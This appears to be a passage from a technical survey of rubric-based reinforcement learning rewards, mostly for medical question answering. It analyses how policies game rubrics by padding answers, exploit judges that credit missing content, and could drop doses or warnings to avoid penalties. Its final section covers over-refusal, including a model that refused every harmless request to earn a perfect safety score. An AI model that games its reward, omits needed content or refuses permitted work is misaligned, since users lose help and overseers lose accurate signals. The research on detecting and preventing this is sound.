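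The drop in factual correctness seems to have come mostly from longer answers rather than less reliable claims. The rating scale counts errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer scores lower even if each claim is just as reliable. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, satisfaction of the presence criteria correlated at 0.44 with the number of claims and at 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims, but at about zero with the error rate.

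On HealthBench questions, the same model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers link these smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges did not see them when giving these ratings, so the balance can't explain the smaller drop in ratings.

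Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar gap when training Qwen3-8B with the same medical rubrics. On difficult HealthBench questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Part of the gap may come from judges crediting content that isn't there, as in *MetaRubric*. Scoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline, raising the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

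### Correcting for length

Long answers also do well on these rubrics when much stronger models write them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) corrects HealthBench scores for length by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI estimated that rate by running several models at different verbosity settings. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest raw score of the five models compared, at 64.2, but the lowest after the correction, at 50.9.

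The correction also raises the scores of short answers, adding about 6 points to an answer of 1,000 characters. If someone used the corrected score as a training reward, deleting a 150-character sentence would add 0.9 points, so the model would be rewarded for dropping any sentence of that length whose content added less. OpenAI describes the correction only as a way to report results. A model can also score higher without writing more. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 52.1 before the correction, against 50.9 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and its answers are about a fifth shorter.

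Rubric training can also make answers shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts with about seven criteria each. Answers to the validation prompts became 33% shorter, while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format. Extra text probably helps less with such criteria than with a list of medical facts, and it gives the model more chances to break an instruction.

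### What silence would have earned

Mahmoud and colleagues use a reward formula that gives full credit for each fault an answer avoids, so if the rubric included penalty criteria, an answer that said nothing could earn points. All the weights in their training data were positive, so the penalty part of the formula was never used. Their study therefore tested rewards for including content, but not whether a policy would leave content out to avoid penalties.

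When they rescored HealthBench answers with this credit, the untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474 with no change to the answers. The two scores imply that penalties carry about a third of the total weight, so an answer that met no positive criterion and committed no listed fault would score about 0.33, only 0.14 less than the model's real answers.

A model would not learn to stay silent from that floor alone, because the floor is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out under GRPO. Several HealthBench penalties are also for omissions, such as failing to advise urgent care, so a blank answer would incur some of them.

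### Higher coverage and worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* places more of the blame on how the reward adds up criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then measured *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, such as whether it clearly states an emergency referral. OpenAI estimates that 500 extra characters add only 0.20 points on the consensus criteria, which supports using them as a check.

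After 300 training steps, coverage had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer had grown from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the damage occurred in the first 50 steps.

One test user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires an emergency referral that excess text doesn't obscure. The other requires the model either to find out the missing details or to give advice for each likely situation.

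The score fell under all three judges, but by different amounts. It dropped 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, 19.3 points under GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4), and 8.2 points under a judge from the same family as the training judge.

The researchers attribute this to summing, which gives each criterion a fixed number of points no matter how hard it is to meet. In their example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. An answer earns 10 points for listing the urgent warning signs and 8 for repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident. A policy that misses the important decision can make up the points by adding statements that meet easy criteria.

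### Criteria that pass or fail together

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. If group $k$ has total weight $\tilde{w}_k$, the reward is

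$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Suppose the policy complies with criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Each small improvement in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{weight of the whole rubric}} \times \text{chance that the group's other criteria all hold}$$

In a 24-point rubric with a group of three 4-point criteria, a policy that becomes 10 percentage points more reliable at one of the three always gains 0.017 in expected reward under a plain sum. Under grouping, it gains 0.041 if it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.002 if it meets each of them 20% of the time. Grouping therefore gives the policy more incentive to finish a nearly complete stage than to meet a few criteria in each of several stages.

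Each group also has a *failure clause*, a sentence naming something that makes the whole group fail regardless of the rest of the answer. In the car accident rubric, the group on recognizing an emergency fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation. This clause directly discourages omission. The group on clear communication fails if the answer uses unexplained jargon. That rule is response-triggered, because the answer has to explain a technical term only if it uses one. The policy can avoid this obligation by using plain words, which in this case is what a patient would want.

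A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Lv and colleagues use activation links to specify how criteria depend on one another, but this method doesn't require that step. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
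| Plain sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Plain sum with a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with the same added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

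ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the plain sum lost and also raised coverage. Limiting length recovered only about one point, so long answers are more a symptom than the cause. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

Strict grouping isn't essential, because asking the judge for one overall score worked equally well. None of the successful variants scores each criterion separately. Answers under ProRubric were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because the reward sums the group scores and adding material can earn credit in more groups.

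Mahmoud and colleagues had instead attributed the problem to rubrics that omit important faults. The last two rows suggest that both explanations are partly right. Adding one criterion that requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised the plain sum by 8.2 points, nearly as much as regrouping the original criteria did, and it raised ProRubric by another 6.3 points, to 43.1. Asking for one overall score with the same criterion did about as well, at 44.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria. That overlap tilts the test in favor of the missing-criteria explanation, but the result is still relevant evidence.

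### Editing answers before training

The researchers also found a way to see what a reward encourages without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one kind of change to each, and graded them again. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Plain sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
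| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the plain sum, deleting the most important recommendation lowers the score by 0.9 points, and naming one more item raises it by 7.3. If the effects add up, an answer that does both gains 6.4 points. Under ProRubric, the two effects cancel exactly. These results are direct evidence of how much the rewards penalize omission, but not of how trained models behave. The penalty is small under every reward. Even ProRubric's, at 2.2 points, is only about twice the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

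Grouping may be one reason why deleting advice still lowers the score so little. A group that has already failed can't fail again, so removing advice from it doesn't change the score. The untrained model misses most of what the rubrics require, and many of its groups have presumably failed before anyone deletes a sentence. Deletion may also have little effect because the answer repeats the advice elsewhere.

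The added criterion for appropriateness makes this worse. When it is included, deleting the key advice lowers the score by 0.5 points under the plain sum and 0.2 under ProRubric. The training judge already marked the criterion unmet for 54.0% of the original answers. Deleting the key sentence raised that only to 57.1%, while adding more rubric terms raised it to 81.7%. The criterion evidently detects padding well but missing advice badly, so a rubric that uses it still needs something else to protect necessary content.

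The same test would work for the dosage rule. An evaluator could take answers that state a dose, remove the dose and its warnings, and grade both versions. If the shortened answers score higher, the current policy would earn more reward by leaving doses out. The evaluator should repeat the test during training, because the result depends on how often the policy's warnings pass, which changes as the policy learns.

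### Appropriate because they were cautious

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1 to "conservative answers that fail most requirements", and the low coverage score of 26.6 is consistent with that. The appropriateness score therefore doesn't show that the model met a standard that training failed to maintain. An answer that makes few definite claims has few chances to obscure its main point or recommend an unnecessary test. Under some of the physicians' criteria, an answer can also ask a question instead of giving advice, as in the fever case.

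The untrained model had never encountered the reward, so this caution isn't avoidance. But it shows a weakness in using appropriateness alone as a target, because a policy trained on that score could improve by saying less, and nobody would notice without a separate measure of coverage. The effect of a strong penalty for drifting from the original model hints at this problem. The penalty brought the plain-sum policy back up to 49.3 on appropriateness, with answers of 4,100 characters, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the policy had mostly stopped learning.

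Still, a small model can give fuller answers without making worse decisions. The researchers trained another copy of the model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate RubricHub answers that had been selected by rubric score. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, better than the untrained model on both and far better than ProRubric on appropriateness. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a stronger model, GPT-5.1, wrote the answers this copy imitated. The copy also lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark.

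### A group made only of prohibitions

Grouping can also create a new incentive to leave content out, which the ProRubric paper does not discuss. The formula counts an avoided fault as compliance, so a blank answer satisfies every criterion in a group that contains only prohibitions. If that group carries 12 of a rubric's 60 points, a blank answer scores 0.20.

Grouping also makes a single mistake lose more points. In the earlier example, including a dose earned 2 points but made three 4-point prohibitions apply. The policy broke each of them 20% of the time, so it lost 2.4 points on average. If the three form a group, the policy keeps the 12 points only when it obeys all of them, which happens 51% of the time, and the average loss rises to 5.9 points. For the dose to be worth including, the policy must obey each prohibition 94% of the time, up from 83% without grouping.

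Putting the credit for the dose into the same group reverses the incentive. An answer without a dose then gets none of the group's 14 points, while an answer with one earns 7.2 on average. The incentive can still be weak if the group includes other requirements that the policy rarely meets. If there are two others and each is met 20% of the time, an answer that states the dose earns the group's points only 4% of the time.

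The published ProRubric prompt makes a group of only prohibitions unlikely, because it asks for a description of what a good answer achieves in each group. In the car accident rubric, the group that forbids a definitive diagnosis also requires a range of possible causes. However, a group of only prohibitions would pass the automatic checks, which only verify the number of groups, their weights and that each criterion appears exactly once. The trained models gave long answers and show little sign of leaving content out. The closest case is on questions that ask for a survey of research, where ProRubric's answers sometimes left out niche methods that the plain-sum model listed. ProRubric scored 1.8 points lower on that benchmark, which is less than its variation between runs.

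*V-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a reward for questions about images, gives credit only for positive criteria, so merely avoiding pitfalls earns nothing. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric. This veto strengthens the incentive to leave out risky content. In the earlier worked example, an answer without a dose earns 6 points out of 10 for certain. If a dose without warnings triggered such a veto, an answer with a dose would earn 8 points when its warnings passed and nothing when they didn't. Stating the dose would then raise the expected score only if the warnings passed more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% under an ordinary 4-point penalty.

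## Judges that give credit for missing content

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the judge reads each answer correctly. When it doesn't, an answer can leave content out without losing points, even when the rubric plainly requires it. *MetaRubric*, by Yuxuan Fan and Jaehong Yoon of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gives an example. A patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions. It neither asks for the location nor suggests a checkup interval, yet the judge marks the location criterion as met.

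Fan and Yoon use the term *vacuous credit* for cases where a judge gives credit for missing content. This is a mistake by the judge, so a more accurate judge would reduce it, whereas vacuous satisfaction is a scoring choice.

### The deletion test

To measure the error, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything the target criterion required and kept the generic statements. The control edit removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the edited answers with the training prompt. The table gives the share of answers that still earned credit.

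| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control is needed because judges withdraw a few awards after any edit. With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content removed only 11 more awards in every 100 than the control did. With GPT-5.4-mini, it removed 25 more. This comparison tests individual criteria directly, whereas the edit test on ProRubric measured the change in the whole reward.

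The retention rates may be somewhat too high, because facts are hard to delete completely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts from clinical notes, and a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. If GPT-5.5 also left traces of the facts it deleted, some of the surviving awards were deserved.

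Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error without editing any answers. They examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it. In 17.9% of these cases, the answer never stated the required claim and the judge inferred it from context. In another 16.6%, the answer stated the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

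### One false award in a group of four

GRPO compares answers with each other, so wrongly giving one answer points also affects answers that the judge graded correctly. Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the stent rubric has 10 points, including 4 for asking where the patient lives. The judge wrongly gives those 4 points to answer B.

| Answer | Asks for the location? | Correct points | Correct advantage | Points with the error | Advantage with the error |
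|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | +0.28 | 6 | −0.45 |
| B | No, but notes that regions differ | 3 | −1.39 | 7 | +0.45 |
| C | No | 5 | −0.28 | 5 | −1.34 |
| D | Yes | 8 | +1.39 | 8 | +1.34 |

The error raises the group's mean from 5.5 to 6.5. Training now makes B, the worst answer, more likely and makes A less likely, even though A asked the question. Fan and Yoon report that correcting a single award can reverse an advantage in this way, but they don't report how often this happened.

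A judge's mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn which phrases earn undeserved credit. Random mistakes would mostly add noise. Judges appear to be consistent. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same material and found that its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, but it agreed only moderately with human experts. Grading an answer several times would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

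When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. The training judge kept giving vacuous credit, meaning credit for missing content, throughout the runs. Fan and Yoon do not report that this credit grew, so the evidence that the policy learned to leave more out is weaker.

### The effect on the dosage rule

A separate credit for stating the dose protects against omission only if the judge notices when the dose is missing. Suppose it awards the dose's $v$ points to a fraction $f$ of answers without one, perhaps because they say "follow the instructions on the label". Suppose it also overlooks missing warnings with probability $g$. If an untriggered rule counts as met, including the dose pays only when

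$$v(1-f) > (1-p)(1-g)\,w$$

If the two error rates are equal, they cancel and the break-even probability does not change. It rises when the judge credits missing doses more often than missing warnings. In the worked example, where $v = 2$ and $w = 4$, a judge that catches every missing warning but credits missing doses at GPT-4o-mini's rate of 82% raises the break-even from 0.5 to 0.91. At GPT-5.4-mini's rate, it is 0.85. The true $f$ for a dose is probably lower, since a missing number should be easier to spot than a missing question.

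The opposite imbalance encourages unsafe doses. If the judge never credits a missing dose but overlooks half of the missing warnings, including the dose raises the expected reward at any $p$ above zero, and adding warnings raises it much less than it would under an accurate judge.

### Scoring whether the content is there

Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage is whether the required information or action is present, and support is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

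$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfaction}},\ u_{\text{coverage}},\ u_{\text{support}})$$

In the stent example, coverage should be 0, so the criterion earns no credit however high the satisfaction score is. An answer with the wrong dose would pass on coverage and fail on satisfaction. However, all three scores come from the same judge in the same call, and a judge that mistakes a remark about regions for a question may make the same mistake when it scores coverage. Repeating the deletion test with the new prompt would show how much of the error remains, but the paper reports the test only for the original prompt.

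The coverage check could also change how a conditional rule works. Under the prompt, the judge must give missing required content zero coverage. An answer with no dose and no warnings might then fail the dosage rule, as if the grader counted untriggered rules as failed. Leaving content out would no longer help the score, but adding an irrelevant stock warning might. Penalty criteria still create an incentive to leave content out, because an answer loses no points for avoiding a fault.

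The method also caps the whole reward at the judge's rating of how well supported the answer's claims are. Suppose adding a dose raises the criterion score from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers that rating from 1 to 0.5. Ignoring a further factor for quality, the reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the policy gets a higher reward by leaving the dose out.

Two other parts of the method give the policy less room to be vague. The first is a second version of each prompt with one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, and labels record whether a criterion stays the same, changes its target or weight, starts applying, or stops applying. The request triggers these changes, so the policy can't avoid a requirement by saying less. The researchers compare eight answers to each version together in one group of 16. Differences in difficulty between the versions add some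 noise to the advantages but don't reward omission.

The second is a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. For example, one question is how many days a patient should wait without improvement before coming back. The researchers keep a training question only if the reader gets it wrong when it has no answer to read, so a policy that omits the fact will usually earn nothing for it. The reader's score has a weight of 0.3, so with about four questions per conversation, as in the evaluation set, each fact is worth about 0.07. That would be enough to reverse the result of the worked example at $p = 0.4$, where omitting the dose scored 0.03 higher than including it.

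### Results and ablations

*MetaRubric* also adjusts the rubric between training stages. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and rewrites vague criteria, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The table compares the full method with plain GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how the algorithm scales its updates but has none of these checks.

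| Benchmark | Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| PubMedQA | Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Gemma-e2b | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The gains over plain GRPO are clear, but Dr. GRPO achieves most of them without checking for missing content, and each configuration was trained only once. PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about a study's abstract, and the HealthBench-Hard figure covers only criteria about accuracy, so neither measures omission directly. The reader's accuracy is a closer measure. For Qwen3-4B, the reader answered 34.9% of the HealthBench-Hard questions correctly after the full method and 31.1% after plain GRPO. The method trains on questions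 of this kind, so some gain is to be expected, and the reader still answered about two thirds of the HealthBench-Hard questions incorrectly.

Removing the coverage and support checks and the cap lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points. The frozen version still had the checks, the paired prompts and the reader, but it scored about 9.9, below plain GRPO's 10.6. So on this benchmark, the checks helped only when the rubric could also change. No ablation removed the reader or the paired prompts, so their separate effects are unknown.

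### Correct, missing or wrong

A judge that can answer only yes or no cannot distinguish missing content from wrong content. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that labels each criterion "correct" (+1), "missing" (0) or "wrong" (−1). The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long answers. The paper compares this with a binary reward that gives 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise.

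Under the binary reward, an attempt that might be right always earns more on average than saying nothing. With three labels, an attempt that is right with probability $q$ and otherwise wrong earns $2q - 1$ on average, so the break-even probability is one half. It can be higher because every rubric also has a general criterion for factual correctness. If a wrong dose also turns that criterion from +1 to −1, an error loses 3 points while a correct attempt gains 1, and the break-even rises to 0.75.

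A vague statement can score higher on average than either a specific one or an omission. Under the prompt, the judge should not mark a statement wrong just because it is imprecise, so "the dose depends on your weight" should earn either 0 or +1. If the judge credits that sentence with probability $h$, and the policy gets the specific dose right with probability $q$, the vague sentence scores higher on average than a specific dose whenever $h > 2q - 1$. A policy that gets the dose right 70% of the time would therefore do better with the vague sentence if the judge accepted it more than 40% of the time. A careful judge should accept it less often than that, because under the prompt related content is not enough for "correct".

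Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each reward. In the full method, a second judge also compares pairs of answers when every answer in a group has the same reward.

| Reward | Medical average | HealthBench-Hard | Tokens per answer, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 49.3 | 32.7 | 5,223 |
| Three labels | 51.5 | 36.4 | 4,738 |
| Three labels with pairwise comparison | 51.8 | 39.0 | 4,481 |

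Answers became shorter and scored better, so they probably didn't lose much useful content. The paper does not report how often the judge used each label, but the reward limits how many criteria can have been missing. The reward reached about 0.75, and it is at most the share of correct criteria minus the share of wrong ones, so at most about 25% of the criteria were missing, and fewer if any were wrong. In the binary runs, which reached rewards of about 0.78 to 0.80, at most 22% were unmet. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them whether the third label made omissions more common. The researchers could count the omissions in the training logs, which contain every verdict.

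*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did measure how often the model declined to answer. It applied the same three rewards to whole answers to short factual questions, which is a close analogue without a rubric. The figures are averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
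| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| +1, 0 for no answer, −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Treating abstentions as neutral more than tripled them, and nearly all the answers they replaced were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B lost more correct answers, and its share of them fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that is +1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail and falls to −1 when they all succeed. The penalty for abstaining is therefore largest on questions the model can reliably answer.

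For the dosage rule, the three labels may not distinguish an answer with neither a dose nor warnings from a dangerous one that gives the correct dose without warnings. The prompt reserves "wrong" for factual errors, so both answers would probably be labeled "missing" on the warnings. The policy then gains nothing by omitting the dose, but it is also not penalized for omitting the warnings. The researchers also rewrite or drop criteria that reward omissions, such as "The response does not mention antibiotics", but keep those that require the answer to state a contraindication.

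### Deciding whether a dose was given

A judge applying the dosage rule must first decide whether the answer contains a dose, and judges are bad at recognizing that something is absent. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on clinical notes that each contained one planted error. The judges ranked notes with added or altered content below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, but did so only 50% to 63% of the time for notes with a missing fact, where chance is 50%.

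Detection improved when the method first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. The best of the original designs flagged only 8.3% of the notes with omissions at a similar false alarm rate. The judges in the deletion test still gave most of the credit they had given before the content was deleted, even though they had a rubric, which should make the task easier because it names the content to look for. One reason may be that the HealthBench criteria in that study averaged about 41 words, long enough for an answer to match only in part. A short separate question, such as "Does the answer state an amount to take?", should be safer.

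Requiring the judge to copy the dose from the answer or write "none" should also help. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice deleted text, found that they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. An empty field for the dose would serve a similar purpose, although none of these studies tested it. A program could then confirm that the copied words appear in the answer, but the judge would still have to read the unit and the context. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a criterion required a radiation dose rate of 2.14 mrem per hour. The judge marked all seven criteria correct for an answer that reached 2.136 but then treated it as a rate per second and gave a final result of 7,690 mrem per hour.

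The same verdict should decide both whether the answer gets credit for the dose and whether the warning rule applies. Suppose the judge decides these separately, and accepts "take the usual amount" as a dose when giving credit but finds no dose when applying the warning rule. If untriggered rules count as met, the answer in the worked example earns $6 + 2 + 4 = 12$ points out of 14, or 0.86. That equals the score for a real dose with full warnings, though the user gets neither a real dose nor the warnings. With one verdict, the phrase either earns the credit and triggers the warning rule or does neither. In the activation links of Lv and colleagues, the parent criterion's score serves both purposes.

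A simple check before training is to grade a blank answer. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, sent every criterion of a medical benchmark to the judge with an empty answer and required the verdict "not met" each time. On the first run, the judge counted the empty answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions and applied a penalty. After Gumus reworded that criterion to require an explicit refusal, the judge returned "not met" for all 745 criteria. But a blank answer is the easiest case, because it has no generic text for the judge to mistake for the missing content. A fuller check would include answers that discuss a medicine at length without giving a dose, and answers that give the dose in unusual words, such as "half a tablet at bedtime".

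## Refusal as a way out of safety rules

In practice, a refusal is the closest a policy comes to a blank answer. "I can't help with that" contains no dose, factual claim or advice, so it triggers none of the rules about them. Refusing a harmless request because refusals score well is the most extreme form of avoidance. Researchers call this over-refusal, and they have measured it far more often than missing doses or caveats because it is easy to recognize.

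Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and that many of the company's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attributed the evasive answers to crowdworkers who had rewarded them, and trained a new assistant to explain its objections instead.

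### Rules chosen by the request

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that scores a refusal according to what the user asked. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

Written guidelines first sort requests into three types. Some requests call for a full answer. Others, such as requests for criminal advice, call for a "hard refusal", which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Messages about self-harm call for a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. The model can't change a request's type by saying less, so this sorting step works like a request-triggered rule.

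A judge then estimates the probability that each of several short propositions is true of the answer. There are 21 in all, including "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" and "contains disallowed content". Combinations of propositions define classes of answer, from ideal to disallowed, and differ by request type. A hard refusal must include a statement of inability to help. An answer that doesn't comply with a harmless request is unacceptable.

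The last step adds the rules to an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained only on human judgments of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the judge's probability for one proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

In an ordinary rubric the author picks the weights, and the order of complying, declining and violating follows from them, often without anyone checking it. Mu and colleagues work in the other direction. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers of known quality. A prompt that calls for a hard refusal might get a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the disallowed content. They then fitted the weights by minimizing the average, over pairs in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, of

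$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\right)$$

A pair of answers adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a refusal 1 point, because the harmful answer does what the user asked. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least 3 points to give it a 1-point lead. On a harmless request where a good answer already leads a refusal by 2.5 points, the rules don't need to add anything. The fitting therefore makes the safety rules only about as strong as the ranking requires.

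The same approach would let someone writing a dosage rule state explicitly that a dose with warnings is better than no dose. But a ranking fixes only the order of the scores, and the break-even probability depends on the gaps between them. In the worked example with an untriggered rule counted as met, complying earned 12 points, declining 10 and violating 8. Most authors would want that order, but the equal gaps put the break-even probability at 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 would require the first gap to be nine times the second. An author who thinks a missing dose is as bad as a missing warning could instead rank the two equally, which removes the second gap and any advantage in leaving the dose out.

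Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, with equal steps between the main classes, and then multiplying those weights by ten.

| Weights | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the ranking | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Larger safety weights increased safety but also led to more refusals, although the difference between the two hand-set versions is small enough to be noise. These figures come from a medium-sized model.

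### A model that refused every harmless request

For comparison, the team trained a model on human safety labels. In its first run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and earned a perfect safety score. This is some of the clearest evidence that a reward can cause omission.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's training data. Annotators had ranked four answers to each prompt, but the answers included a refusal as a bad example for only a third of the harmless prompts. The data had about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored a refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, so an imbalance in a small amount of data was enough to cause this.

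The team fixed the data by including a refusal among the poor answers to every harmless prompt, and used the retrained model as its baseline. Rule-based rewards don't need this fix, because the judge penalizes any needless refusal the policy writes. Team members then rated answers from the largest models without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
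|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels, repaired | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards cut needless refusals from 15.3% to 3.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives equal weight to needless refusals and harmful answers, and a model with no safety training can score higher than the one trained on human safety labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, the automatic check found disallowed content in about 31% of the answers from the helpfulness-only model, 4% from the model with rule-based rewards and 0.2% from the one trained on human labels. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding the worst answers could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels, despite its needless refusals.

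A weak judge also pushes the policy towards refusal. With the smallest judge, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal. Presumably, a stock refusal is easier to recognize than a complete and accurate answer. With the largest judge, both rates were below 2%. Needless refusals also became rarer as the judge grew.

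By design, the rules leave one kind of omission in place. An ideal hard refusal must contain no additional content, so a reply that declines the dangerous part of a request but helps with the rest falls short.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

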